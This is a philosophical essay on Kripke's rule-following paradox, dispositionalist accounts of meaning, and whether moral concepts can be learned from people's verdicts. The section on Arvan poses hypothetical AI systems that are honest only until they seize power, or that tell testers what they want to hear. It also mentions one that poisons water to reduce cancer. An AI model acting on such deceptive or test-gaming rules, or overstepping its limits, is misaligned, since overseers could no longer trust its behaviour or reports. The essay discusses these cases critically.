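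Simplicity can separate the concept from scattered mistakes. Suppose a short rule fits 950 out of 1,000 verdicts, and the other 50 are careless slips. Recording which 50 they are would take about 280 binary digits and would not help predict the next verdict. A program that looks for short hypotheses will therefore keep the rule and ignore the slips.

But suppose the 50 exceptions are all stories that mention a kind motive first. One short sentence can describe them and also predict new verdicts, so the program will learn it along with the rule. A preference for simplicity removes whatever is irregular, so it won't remove mistakes that follow a simple pattern.

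A mistake can even be simpler than the correct procedure. Smith adds without carrying, which takes one step fewer than correct addition, so a learner that looked for the shortest method that produces his answers would find no mistakes in them.

### Why addition and not quaddition?

David Lewis used simplicity differently, claiming in 1983 that addition is a more *natural* thing to mean than quaddition, the function that "quus" stands for. Natural properties, in Lewis's sense, make things genuinely alike. Green things resemble each other in a way that grue things don't, since some grue things are green and others are blue. If a speaker's use of a word fits two meanings equally well, on this view she means the more natural one.

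Kripke had already rejected a more ordinary appeal to simplicity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the answers to the sceptic he considered. Scientists use simplicity to choose between hypotheses about some fact. The sceptic says there is no fact about what Jones meant, so there is nothing for the simpler hypothesis to be right about. Lewis's proposal avoids this objection because he treats naturalness as part of what makes it true that Jones meant addition, rather than as evidence that Jones meant it.

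The proposal also seems to avoid the objection that speakers don't infer what they mean. If Lewis is right, Jones doesn't have to look back over his sums and conclude that addition best explains them, because addition is more natural than quaddition whether or not he has ever compared the two functions. But this makes it harder to see how Jones knows what he means. Crispin Wright thinks a theory of meaning should explain how people know this effortlessly and without inference, and a fact Jones has never considered doesn't obviously explain it.

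Boghossian doubts that naturalness applies to functions at all. Natural properties are easiest to believe in when they explain how things behave, as mass and electric charge do. Addition and quaddition each pair numbers with numbers, and neither causes anything. A defender of Lewis could say that addition is more natural because its definition is shorter, without the extra clause about 57 that quaddition needs. But the length of a definition depends on which terms we start with.

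### Simple in which terms?

Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue", asked why green emeralds support the claim that all emeralds are green but not the claim that all emeralds are grue. The date in the definition of "grue" can't by itself explain the difference, because which definitions mention a date depends on which words a language treats as basic. Suppose a language's basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue if first observed before the date and green if first observed after it. Its speakers would have to mention the date to define "green", since a green thing is grue if first observed before the date and bleen otherwise.

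*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts that Goodman eventually concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is *entrenched*, meaning that people have long used it to classify things and justify their predictions. For all we know, this is a historical accident. A program has no such history of its own, and a rule that is short when stated in terms of the features the program computes may be long in English, or vice versa.

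A well-chosen assumption about the rule can still do a great deal. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) studies functions on lists, such as reversing the order. If we delete all the even numbers from a list and then reverse it, we get the same result as if we reverse it and then delete them. Once we assume that an unknown function behaves like this for every such deletion, we can work out what it does to a long list from what it does to parts of that list. Without some such assumption, any function that fits the examples could be the right one. (A sceptic could question the assumption too, as the paper grants.)

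The right moral verdict, however, may change if we delete a single detail from a case, such as the fact that the nurse's patient had begged to hear the truth.

### Acts with nothing in common

In 1981 John McDowell argued that the acts a moral concept covers may have nothing in common that can be described in non-moral terms. If cruelty is such a concept, an outsider who didn't share the concerns behind it couldn't work out which new acts are cruel, even from a non-moral description of every act that people have correctly called cruel.

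*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) calls this the *shapeless thesis* and compares moral concepts with Wittgenstein's example of games. Tennis resembles baseball in one respect and baseball resembles some board game in another, but there is no single feature that all games have in common. Wrong acts might likewise include killings, lies and broken promises that share nothing except being wrong.

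If McDowell is right, moral concepts are themselves irregular, so favoring simple rules is the wrong way to separate them from people's mistakes. A program that preferred simple rules might learn that lying is always wrong and treat correct judgments about permissible lies as errors.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that there must be a pattern. Their argument has three steps:

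1. People learn a moral concept from finitely many examples.
2. They can then apply it correctly to cases they have never met.
3. The best explanation is that the cases have something in common, perhaps something enormously complex, which people have picked up.

Non-moral information clearly affects people's verdicts. In their example, we hear that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. We change our minds when we learn that breaking it saved a life, then change them back when we learn that many more people died as a result.

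The common feature could be a disjunction. If some games have feature F1, others F2 and the rest F3, then every game has F1 or F2 or F3. A disjunction that only lists individual acts would be trivial, since any collection of acts shares the feature of being one of the acts in it. Tsu takes Jackson, Pettit and Smith to mean a disjunction of general features, which would also cover new cases.

Jay Garfield objected that people could learn such a pattern only if it was short and clear, and nobody has managed to state one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes a similar argument from other critics of moral principles, who say philosophers have failed for so long to agree on any because there are none to find. These arguments seem weak, because people recognize faces and ungrammatical sentences without being able to say how, and nobody concludes that there is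 no pattern in what they recognize.

The second step of the reply is more doubtful. People extend "wrong" to new cases in similar ways, so their responses very likely follow a pattern. But unless those responses are mostly correct, it doesn't follow that there is a pattern in the acts that really are wrong. Jackson, Pettit and Smith assume the responses are mostly correct when they say that people can apply the concept correctly.

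### What a successful predictor would show

If a verdict predictor read descriptions that contain no moral words and predicted people's answers to thousands of new and varied cases, that would be good evidence that the answers follow a pattern in non-moral terms, and that a finite machine can learn this pattern from finitely many examples. It would also help answer Garfield, since the pattern could exist in a network's settings even if nobody could put it into words.

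But the pattern would be in what people call wrong. If they make regular mistakes, those mistakes would be part of the pattern. Their verdicts might even follow a pattern when the acts that are actually wrong do not, because people rely on rough rules for cases that are too subtle for them.

McDowell could also question whether the predictor works in non-moral terms. A language model's training text is full of praise and blame, so the model may group acts as people with moral concerns do. McDowell never denied that someone who had picked up those concerns could apply a moral concept to new cases. To rule this out, researchers would have to train a model on text without any moral talk, which would leave out much of what people write about each other. They would also need neutral descriptions of the acts, which might mean writing "took her purse" instead of "stole her purse".

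A predictor's failure would not refute Jackson, Pettit and Smith either. They allow the pattern to be enormously complex, so the predictor might have failed because it had too few examples.

### The simplest explanation of what a person does

Even if moral concepts do have a pattern, a theorem about preferences raises a further problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann consider a program that tries to infer what someone wants from what she does. For example, a smoker might say she wants to quit and then buy another packet. Her desire to smoke may be stronger than she admits, or she may want to stop but lack the willpower.

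The program has to work out two things together. One is her *reward function*, R, which gives a number for how much she wants to do each thing in each situation. The other is her *planner*, p, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. Her *policy*, π, is the complete list of what she would do in every situation. An explanation of her behaviour is any pair that produces this policy:

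$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the program already has the person's whole policy, π, so further observation can't help it. They then prove that any reward function is compatible with what she does, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and produces π regardless. Acting cautiously doesn't remove the risk either. Whatever the program does on her behalf, its worst possible loss across the reward functions she might have is at least half of the greatest loss possible.

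It is natural to reply that the program should choose the simplest pair. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and argue as follows:

1. Any pair that explains the policy also lets us calculate it, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. We can construct several absurd pairs from the policy with a few extra instructions.
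3. So the absurd pairs are among the simplest explanations.

The table lists these pairs and one more that is about as simple as the reasonable explanation. The right-hand column gives the corresponding hypothesis about people's moral verdicts.

| What the person wants and how she acts | What people's concept covers and how they judge |
|---|---|
| She wants exactly what she does and never errs. | "Wrong" covers exactly what most people call wrong, and the majority never errs. |
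| She wants the opposite of what she does and always makes the worst choice. | "Wrong" covers exactly what most people don't call wrong, and the majority always errs. |
| She wants nothing and acts by a fixed routine. | People have no concept of wrongness and say "wrong" by a fixed routine. |
| Her wants are the reverse of what we reasonably think, and so are her biases. | The concept requires the opposite verdict in every case, and the majority errs exactly where we thought it was right. |

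The theorem depends partly on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the reasonable explanation was a single character and all the others were extremely long. The result holds for languages in which simple operations, such as choosing the largest of several numbers, need only short programs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the influence seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation has to specify how much each such bias distorts people's choices. If we instead assume that people want exactly what they choose, we don't have to separate the bias from the preference.

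### A majority that never errs

The same argument works for a concept and the mistakes people make in applying it. Let m(x) be the majority verdict on a description x, and let c(x), as before, be the verdict that the concept requires. Let d(x) be 1 if the majority is mistaken about x and 0 if it isn't. Then:

$$m(x) = c(x) \quad \text{if } d(x) = 0$$

$$m(x) = 1 - c(x) \quad \text{if } d(x) = 1$$

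Anyone who knows c and d can calculate m, so a description of c and d together can't be much shorter than the shortest description of m. The hypothesis that c is the same as m, and d is always 0, takes only a few more words to describe than m itself. This hypothesis is therefore always among the simplest, however many mistakes the majority makes.

In the nurse's case, this is the hypothesis that people mean *wrong-as-told*. The ordinary explanation is that the wording misled many of them. If the wording's effect is easy to state, the two explanations may be about equally simple. The ordinary one can't be much simpler. So although the proof about verdict data left room for a preference for simple concepts, counting only the concept's length would be misleading, because a simple concept may need a long account of people's mistakes to fit what they say.

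People nevertheless make judgments about each other's wants and failings all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation alone, and call these *normative assumptions*. For moral verdicts, one example would be "The order of the sentences can't make an act wrong", which lets researchers rule out *wrong-as-told* immediately.

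In practice, recording what people say about mistakes would help a program learn such assumptions, but these statements are more behaviour that the program would have to explain. People may also be wrong about what counts as a mistake, and people from different cultures disagree about what is rational.

### Honest until midnight

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, thinks puzzles like Kripke's and Goodman's make it impossible to align AI systems reliably with human values. He published the argument in 2024 and summarized it the next year in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. In his example, a language model might have learned to tell humans the truth, or to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then lie. Everything researchers could observe before that date fits both rules.

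The date has passed, but Arvan could replace it with any later one. He argues that for each rule we want a system to follow, infinitely many harmful rules fit the same evidence. He doesn't think looking inside the network helps, because researchers would still be observing it in only a few of the situations it may face. He concludes that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment.

The argument seems to apply equally to a child. Suppose her parents teach her to tell the truth. Everything she says before she turns forty fits both *tell the truth* and *tell the truth until forty*. If rival rules like these meant we could never reliably infer what an AI system had learned, we could never infer that a child had learned to be honest, or what she meant by "table".

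Arvan says we can make AI systems behave well enough only in the way we do with people, using police, armies and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But this relies on the same kind of inference. A man who fears prison today might be disposed to fear it only until next March. If we can reasonably dismiss that possibility, we need a further reason not to dismiss the corresponding possibility about a machine.

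*Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests that we can assume gravity won't stop next year because simple explanations tend to be right about nature, but that a language model's learning process may have complex effects nobody intended. A commenter replied that the same argument would rule out a reliable computer chip. Nobody could test every division a chip might perform, and in 1994 Intel had to recall a processor that sometimes divided wrongly, at a cost of $475 million. Intel then turned to mathematical proofs that its designs were correct, and according to the commenter it had avoided another major recall of that kind for thirty years. Engineers therefore have methods besides testing samples, but this is less reassuring about honesty because nobody knows how to specify it as exactly as division.

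The existence of infinitely many rivals also doesn't imply a high probability of misalignment. We could give the honest rule a probability of 0.9, the first harmful rule 0.05, the next 0.025, and so on, halving each time. The infinitely many harmful rules would then have a total probability of only 0.1. Whether these figures are reasonable depends on the system, not on the number of rivals.

A preference for simplicity helps against rules with arbitrary dates, because each date takes extra words to state. It helps much less against a rule such as *say what the testers want to hear while they are testing*, which is about as short as *tell the truth* and which training might produce for an obvious reason. Arvan is right that a system following this rule could pass many tests. But researchers can look for evidence of it, for instance by testing whether a system behaves differently when it seems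 to think nobody is checking. We also know more about how people are likely to behave in new situations than about how AI systems are, since we have lived with people for a long time and are people ourselves. So Arvan's examples support caution about test results, but they don't show that reliable alignment is impossible.

### Learning to go on in the same way

José Antonio Pérez-Escobar and Deniz Sarikaya drew a more practical conclusion from Wittgenstein in 2024. They agree that no instruction settles every case someone might apply it to, but they think this is as true of people as of machines. Wittgenstein thought, for example, that the order "Leave the room and don't leave the room" baffles us because nobody has trained us to do anything with it. With different training, we might leave the room in our imagination while staying in our chairs.

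People usually follow rules in similar ways because their psychology and training are similar and they belong to the same groups. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya therefore advise designers to consider these psychological, social and cultural factors when they build training sets. Designers should still make their instructions as precise as they can. An AI system told to reduce the number of people with cancer might poison the water supply, and a better instruction would forbid this. But no instruction will forbid every bad way of carrying it out, so the system also needs training in how people would apply it.

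This is sensible advice, and it doesn't require an answer to Kripke's sceptic. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya want machines to agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Arvan asks for a guarantee about every future situation, but most parents do reasonably well without such a guarantee about their children.

Agreement is less helpful when the people themselves are mistaken. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya observe that a system trained on biased experts' judgments usually learns to reproduce their decisions, though its designers hope it will overcome the bias. Barman and colleagues point out that other people can go on correcting a speaker, while a model taking a test is compared only with a fixed record of past judgments. More correction would help with careless verdicts. But if nearly everyone approved of lying to dying patients, they would correct a machine that objected to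 the nurse's lie, just as they would correct a child.

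## Can a competent speaker be described without circularity?

Smith forgets to carry when he adds. A dispositionalist might say that something interferes with him, and that what he means by "+" depends on the answers he would give without that interference. This reply appeals to a speaker's *idealized competence*, which is how she would use a word if nothing ever caused her to make a mistake. This competence is hard to describe without assuming what she means.

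### Coffee and carrying

Suppose Smith carries digits in sums only after he has had his morning coffee. If he means addition, the coffee removes whatever was interfering with him. If he means addition without carrying, the coffee interferes, since it makes him answer "38" to 19 + 19 when his own rule requires "28". We can't find out which he means by asking what he would say without interference, because we would already need to know which he means to tell whether the coffee interferes.

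Kripke's objection to imagining Jones with a bigger brain (p. 28) applies here too, because the claim that Jones would give the sum if nothing interfered assumes that he intends addition. A speaker has some dispositions when she is rested and others when she is tired. Guardo (2022) argues in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein’s Monster* that dispositionalists cannot justify privileging one set over the other in determining what she means.

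Idealization is not suspicious in itself. Jerry Fodor pointed out that nobody knows everything that would be true if gases were ideal, but we know that their volume would vary inversely with pressure. Boghossian accepted this point in 1989 but warned that some idealizations are not legitimate. A tortoise would overtake a hare if it were much bigger and faster, but this doesn't give any actual tortoise the ability to do so. He admitted that nobody had a systematic account of which idealizations are legitimate, and at the time he thought it was up to Kripke to show that the dispositionalist's were not.

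Physicists can say what makes a gas ideal (its molecules take up no room and don't attract each other) without mentioning the law relating its volume and pressure. A dispositionalist similarly needs to describe ideal conditions for a speaker without mentioning what her words mean.

### A cow on a dark night

Boghossian thought Kripke had dismissed non-circular descriptions of a competent speaker too quickly, and he tried to prove that none could succeed. He imagines a man who means *horse* by "horse" but would also call certain horsey-looking cows "horse" on a dark enough night. If the word's extension includes everything the man is disposed to call "horse", then his word means *horse or cow*, and he has made no mistake.

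Consulting other speakers doesn't help, because they can make the same mistake. Boghossian argues that if a cow in the dark can fool one man into calling it a horse, it could also fool 17,000 people just like him. This is a *systematic error*, a mistake that most people make in the same direction on the same kind of case. If correct use were simply the community's actual use, everybody's word "horse" would mean *horse or cow*.

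The obvious remedy is to consider only what a speaker says in good light. More generally, a theorist could look for *optimal conditions*, in which a speaker applies a word only to what it means. Fred Dretske suggested the conditions in which she first learned the word. But if her teacher had shown her a cow that looked like a horse in the dark during those lessons, she would probably have called it a horse then too.

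Boghossian sets two requirements for optimal conditions. They must make mistakes impossible, and the theorist must describe them without using any notion of meaning or content. He argues that nobody can meet both, and his example this time is a currawong, an Australian bird that someone might take for a magpie:

1. What a person judges when she sees something depends on what else she believes.
2. A currawong could make her think "That's a magpie" if she believed that magpies look like that, or that all the birds nearby are magpies, or that the Pope is always right and has called this bird a magpie.
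3. Optimal conditions for "magpie" must therefore exclude every set of beliefs that could lead her to take something else for a magpie.
4. There seems to be no end to these sets, so nobody can list them one by one.
5. To exclude them all at once, the theorist would have to say, in non-semantic terms, what makes something a belief with a certain content.
6. But that is what the theory was supposed to explain. Anyone who could already do it would have no need of the theory.

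Good lighting, sobriety and a full night's sleep don't help with these mistakes, because a wide-awake person can have false beliefs about birds.

The argument does not rule out that some physical description of a person's brain happens to fit only situations in which she has no misleading beliefs about magpies. But a theorist who could not already tell which brain states were which beliefs would have no reason to trust such a description. So the argument is stronger against the claim to have found optimal conditions than against the weaker claim that they exist. Miller later returned to these questions by examining Boghossian's argument, and Weir by sketching a behaviouristic account of the difference between how we apply terms and how we ought to apply them.

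Båve thinks opponents of dispositionalism exaggerate the number of things that can go wrong. They mention tiredness, drink, confusion and a few others, then add "and so on", but he has not found a long list. His own account of *and* excludes all the unhelpful beliefs at once by requiring that the person have no reason against the inference. But the requirement refers to reasons, so it wouldn't satisfy Boghossian's demand for a description free of meaning and content.

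For *horse*, Båve suggests that a competent speaker is disposed to apply the concept in response to certain perceptions. This condition is easier to meet than recognizing every horse. But a cow seen in the dark may produce the same perceptions, so something other than the disposition has to make it true that the concept doesn't apply to the cow.

### Fodor's asymmetry

Fodor tried to explain meaning without appealing to optimal conditions. Horses cause people to think "horse", and so do some cows at night. According to Fodor, the second connection depends on the first. If horses didn't cause "horse" thoughts, the cows wouldn't either, but if the cows stopped causing them, horses still would. In his view, a word or mental symbol means whatever its other causes depend on in this one-sided way, which philosophers call *asymmetric dependence*.

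It fits how we usually think about mistakes. The man in the field calls the cow "horse" because he takes it for one of the things he calls "horse", but nobody calls a horse "horse" because they take it for a cow.

The objection is that the dependence doesn't always run in the right direction. If every horse grew bright purple stripes, people might fail to recognize horses but could still mistake an ordinary brown cow for one in the dark. Fodor has to set this case aside and consider only cases in which horses stop causing "horse" for the right sort of reason. The obvious reason is that the speaker no longer uses the word for horses, but that is a change in what she means. Fodor could reply that the dependence holds between general laws, not between particular encounters with animals. We would still want an explanation of why those laws depend on each other as he says, and it couldn't rely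 on the fact that "horse" means horse.

Boghossian argued elsewhere that Fodor's theory faces the same difficulties as the appeal to optimal conditions. If cows can stop causing "horse" while horses still cause it, and the same is true of every other misleading cause, there should be a possible situation in which only horses cause "horse". That situation would have to be free of every misleading set of beliefs. Fodor can reply that his theory requires only that the dependence exist, and that he never promised to describe the situation.

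### Millikan's functions

Ruth Millikan explains mistakes by comparing them to biological failures. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, since hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood. A diseased heart still has that function even if it can't perform it. Similarly, Millikan holds that a state in an animal represents whatever condition had to hold for such states to help the animal's ancestors in the usual way. The state is false when it occurs without that condition.

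Something can have a function even if it usually fails to perform it. Very few sperm ever fertilize an egg, although that is their function. If content depends on function, we can say what people are thinking about without assuming that they are usually right about it.

The usual objection is that natural selection leaves too many candidates for what a state represents. A frog snaps at flies, and its ancestors survived because they did too. The state that triggers the snap might represent a fly, a small dark moving thing or food, and all three were present when snapping helped its ancestors. Millikan chooses food, because food kept the ancestors alive. This answer is reasonable for frogs but harder to extend to the person who mistook a currawong for a magpie, since confusing the two may never have affected anyone's survival.

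Millikan's theory also has to deal with quus-like rules, because natural selection has acted only on past cases. She replied in 1990 that the right rule is the one that explains why the ancestors succeeded, and that an extra clause about cases none of them met would add nothing to the explanation. This gives her theory an advantage over a list of dispositions, because the explanation of past success is supposed to be a fact about the world. But the sceptic can ask why the better explanation should determine the rule for a new case. This resembles the dispute over whether Lewis can use naturalness to rule out quaddition.

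Biological function does not guarantee truth either. When a man mistakes a cow for a horse in the dark, his eyes may be working properly. Millikan can reply that eyes perform their function only in the conditions that helped earlier eyes perform it, including enough light. This reply makes her theory look like a theory about optimal conditions, although Boghossian declined to say whether it was one.

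### Warren's clear-headed adder

Jared Warren's *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020) gives up the search for conditions that make mistakes impossible. He wants only conditions in which a speaker nearly always gives the answer that fits her meaning. The theory has three main notions, set out by Berg (2025), in *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*:

- A situation is *normal* if nothing inside or outside the speaker interferes with her general cognitive functioning. She isn't drunk, exhausted or badly hungover, for example.
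- A disposition is *general* if she acts on it in the overwhelming majority of situations of the relevant kind.
- An answer is *stable* if the proportion of other answers approaches zero as she makes more and more independent attempts.

In *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox*, Lane quotes the final version of Warren's account, in which Warren imagines filling in a table of a speaker's answers. He enters "125" in row 68, column 57 if she has a general disposition to give "125" as her stable answer to 68 + 57 in normal situations. On this account, the function she means by "+" is the one the completed table describes.

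Nobody could fill in the cells for inaccessible numbers by waiting for an answer, so Warren builds long calculations from single steps. When we add on paper, each step starts with two digits and a carry of 0 or 1 from the previous column, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible steps. If a speaker has the right disposition for each of the 200, those dispositions together determine an answer for numbers of any length.

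Warren's account is better than one that imagines the speaker with a bigger brain. On one common analysis, described in the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a person is disposed to do something in certain conditions if she does it in every nearby possible situation where those conditions hold. Nobody has a brain the size of the universe in any nearby situation, so on this analysis the speaker has no disposition to add inaccessible numbers. Each step in Warren's account requires only something like adding 7 and 8, which an ordinary brain can do. Sultanescu (2025) discusses Kripke's remarks on finitude further.

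The method still depends on an answer to the error problem. A speaker who slips in one step out of a thousand will get every column right about 37% of the time in a sum with a thousand columns, and about once in 22,000 attempts in a sum with ten thousand. Her actual answers to very long sums would almost always be wrong, but Warren can still fill in the cells with the right ones because she does each step correctly in the vast majority of cases. If she forgets to carry in the seventeenth step, this is a mistake because in normal situations she is disposed to carry there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Warren accepts that his answer to the finitude problem relies on this treatment of mistakes.

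A sceptic may ask why a step in the billionth column is the same step as one in the second. Warren's 200 dispositions depend only on the digits and what was carried, so the position of the column makes no difference. Lane objects that this takes for granted what counts as the same sign. Wittgenstein asked how anyone knows, after writing "2" five hundred times, what it is to write the same figure again. If repeating a sign already involves following a rule, a theory that starts from repeated signs assumes part of what it is meant to explain.

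Lane thinks this also defeats theories of meaning based on causes or communities. The objection seems too strong. A vending machine accepts coins of a certain size without following a rule about what counts as the same coin, and a speaker's eyes may respond to shapes in a similar way. A dispositionalist could start from such physical similarities and then try to explain meaning.

The word "interfering" in the first definition is more troublesome. Berg observes that people would answer differently without oxygen, yet nobody thinks oxygen interferes with adding. Warren appeals to the circumstances in which a speaker's cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed, which always included oxygen. But those mechanisms also evolved without spectacles, and a short-sighted speaker reads the digits better with them. We would say the spectacles help her, but it isn't clear that we would say so because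 of the history of her cognitive mechanisms.

### Does the description select addition?

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alexander Miller and Olivia Sultanescu raise a more general objection. Suppose Jones has all the dispositions that Warren requires for addition. He might mean addition and be answering correctly, or he might mean one of infinitely many quus-like functions and be answering incorrectly, even though he is sober, rested and consistent. Miller and Sultanescu ask how a description of normal situations could exclude all of these functions without stating that Jones means addition.

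A defender of Warren can reply that it doesn't have to exclude them as a matter of logic. Warren claims that Jones's dispositions *ground* his meaning, so that he means addition because he has them. As in Soames's comparison with water and H2O, the dispositions could settle the meaning even though nobody could deduce it from them.

The notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry consider this defence and reply that the objection is about how Warren specifies the dispositions. Why should the chosen normal situations determine addition, out of all the functions Jones might mean? And why think a theorist can choose those situations without assuming that Jones means addition?

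The defence answers the original objection, since a theory of what makes something true need not make every alternative contradictory. The reply is better understood as a request for evidence that Warren has found the right ground, and Guardo's argument about privilege amounts to the same request. Warren can offer some evidence, since his theory assigns the expected meanings to most ordinary speakers without mentioning those meanings in its definitions. The critics think he has to explain why clear-headed answers matter, while a defender may think it is enough that a theory based on them gets the right results. Better definitions of "normal" won't settle that disagreement, because it is partly about what a philosophical explanation has to do. It is easier to check whether the theory gets the right results.

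### Elms, unicorns and prime-numbered tries

One of Berg's counterexamples is *temporal quaddition*, which requires a speaker to use quus on her prime-numbered attempts (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on) and to add on the rest. If she answers "125" to 68 + 57 every time, her answers conflict with temporal quaddition on 25 of the first 100 attempts, 1,229 of the first 10,000 and 78,498 of the first million. The proportion falls towards zero because prime numbers become rarer. Berg argues that, by the definition of stability, the speaker's answers therefore fit temporal quaddition as well as addition.

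Warren can fairly reply that his table has only one cell for 68 + 57, and the speaker's stable entry there is "125". A rule whose answer depends on how many times she has tried doesn't fit in the table. Berg could ask why the speaker's meaning must fit in such a table, which would be a new version of the sceptic's question about rival principles.

Berg also returns to the cows on the dark night. Because the situation isn't normal, he thinks Warren can explain what the speaker means by "horse" there only by appealing to what she would mean in better conditions. This seems unfair to dispositionalists. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, and a speaker in a dark field still has the dispositions she has in daylight. If those dispositions determine what she means by "horse", she can mean the same thing by it in the dark.

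Hilary Putnam's example of people who can't tell elms from beeches is a harder case for Warren. Berg imagines such a speaker who calls both kinds of tree "elm", in good light and with a clear head. The speaker agrees that elms and beeches are different and that "elm" names only one of them. Yet her dispositions are general and stable, so Warren's theory implies that by "elm" she means *elm or beech*. If she used the two words at random, the theory would imply that she meant nothing by either.

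Warren could add that the speaker is disposed to defer to people who know about trees. This would explain why she takes back her answer when a botanist corrects her. But it makes her meaning depend on what the botanist means by "elm", which the theory then has to explain. Berg thinks this abandons the project of explaining a speaker's meaning by her own dispositions. It might instead be a first step in a longer explanation, if the experts' own use doesn't depend on deferring to somebody else, but even then experts can make systematic errors.

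Other dispositionalists add information to the list of good conditions. According to Berg, Michael Johnson and Jennifer Nado propose that a speaker means red by "red" if she would apply it to red things once she had all the relevant information. This works well for the elms. It also fits Berg's example of a woman who calls some horses "cows" because she has a false idea of what cows look like. When she learns what cows look like, she should change her answer, which would make no sense if her word had covered those horses all along. But we have to know what a speaker means before we can tell which information is relevant. For example, whether anatomy is relevant to calling a whale a fish depends on what she means by "fish".

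Words that apply to nothing raise a different problem. Someone who sees white horses in the distance may mistake them for unicorns. We can't explain what she means by saying that in normal situations she applies "unicorn" only to unicorns, because there are no unicorns. A dispositionalist could appeal to what she would say if she met a unicorn, or to what she infers from the word, such as that the animal has a horn. The second suggestion resembles Båve's account of "and", and both go beyond a record of which things a speaker applies a word to.

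Warren concedes that some mistakes will remain: "I do not claim that errors are impossible in normal situations." Berg considers this fatal. He asks what standard those mistakes could violate if a speaker's dispositions in normal situations determine what she means. Warren can answer that an occasional slip conflicts with the reply she gives in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. But he can't say this about a mistake she regularly makes with a clear head. If Smith regularly forgets to carry even when he is rested and undisturbed, Warren's theory still implies that he means addition without carrying, as the simple theory did.

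### Doing without right answers

Boghossian concluded that nobody can explain meaning in non-semantic terms, but he didn't conclude that meaning doesn't exist. We can describe a competent adder by saying that she means addition and gives the sum unless she makes a mistake. This is circular only if we use it to explain what meaning is. *Non-reductionists* think that facts about meaning, or about the contents of thoughts, need no explanation in other terms. Kripke called this move "desperate" because it leaves a mysterious state that settles infinitely many cases yet fits inside a finite mind. Boghossian replied that Kripke had given no independent reason to find such states mysterious, though he admitted it is hard to see how they could cause anything.

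Guardo (2025), in *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism*, keeps dispositions but gives up standards of correctness. He agrees with the sceptic that nothing makes one use of a word correct and another incorrect, but denies that this rules out communication. He argues that meaning consists in agreement between speakers' dispositions or, for a speaker who lives alone, in the stability of her own.

Guardo's view differs from the view that whatever the community says is correct. If 17,000 people call a cow a horse in the dark, the community view implies that they are all correct. On his, they agree with each other, and there is no further question about whether they used the word correctly. He therefore doesn't need to identify normal situations or explain why people's answers count for more when they are rested than when they are tired. A farmer who asks a neighbour to bring a horse will usually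 get one because their dispositions match, and on this account communication requires nothing more.

The drawback is that Smith no longer makes mistakes in using "+". His teacher can say that his answers differ from everyone else's and train him to give the usual ones, but can't say that "28" was incorrect given what he meant. The same goes for the people who called whales fish. They agreed with each other for centuries, and later speakers came to use "fish" differently. Most philosophers in this debate think a theory of meaning has to allow that people like these may have been wrong by the standard set by what they meant. Guardo thinks we should revise our idea of meaning so that it no longer requires such a standard.

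## Can a competent moral judge be described without circularity?

A survey about the nurse's lie records the verdict of anyone who answers. Researchers who want to know what "wrong" applies to would do better with the verdicts of people who judge such cases well. But if the researchers identify good judges by checking whether their verdicts are right, the researchers must already know which acts are wrong. Several philosophers have tried to describe a good judge in some other way.

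### Rawls's competent judges

John Rawls made an early and unusually detailed attempt in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He was looking for principles to settle conflicts between people's interests, and he planned to test them against the judgments of competent people. A *competent judge* has four characteristics:

1. He is at least normally intelligent.
2. He knows what an average intelligent person knows about the world, and he knows the facts of the case.
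3. He is reasonable. He follows the evidence, looks for reasons on both sides, is willing to change his mind, and tries to allow for his own prejudices.
4. He understands the interests in conflict, from his own life or by imagining them, and considers each as carefully as if it were his own.

Rawls deliberately left what the judge decides out of his list of a competent judge's characteristics. He wanted to use the fact that competent judges seem to follow a principle without thinking about it as evidence for that principle. If he had defined a competent judge as someone who follows the principle, this would have been no evidence for it. He chose characteristics that generally help people come to know things. An ideology, by contrast, treats members of some race or class as the competent judges, although belonging to it has no known connection with knowing anything.

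Rawls counts only some of a competent judge's verdicts as *considered judgments*. The judge must have nothing to fear or gain from the verdict. He must have looked into the facts, let everyone concerned state their side, and feel certain of his verdict. He must not have reached it by deliberately applying an ethical principle. The verdict must also be stable, meaning that competent judges have given the same one in similar cases at other times and places. Finally, the conflict must be actual rather than hypothetical, so Rawls would have excluded verdicts on runaway boxcars and on the Moral Machine's crashes.

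Suppose the nurse's lie really happened and all the respondents were competent. 80% of those who read about the lie first call it wrong, compared with 40% of those who read about the motive first. Neither verdict is stable, so Rawls would set both aside. A predictor trained only on considered judgments would learn neither the mistaken verdict nor the correct one.

Rawls wrote that considered judgments may "contain certain deviations, or confusions", and he claimed only that principles which reproduce these judgments can be presumed to come close to the reasonable ones. He also denied that such principles explain what moral words mean.

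His list relies on a view of what morality is about, though it doesn't assume any particular moral verdict. He included the fourth characteristic because people believe that fair decisions require it. Someone who thought that morality consisted in obeying God would look for piety instead.

### Ideal observers and full acquaintance

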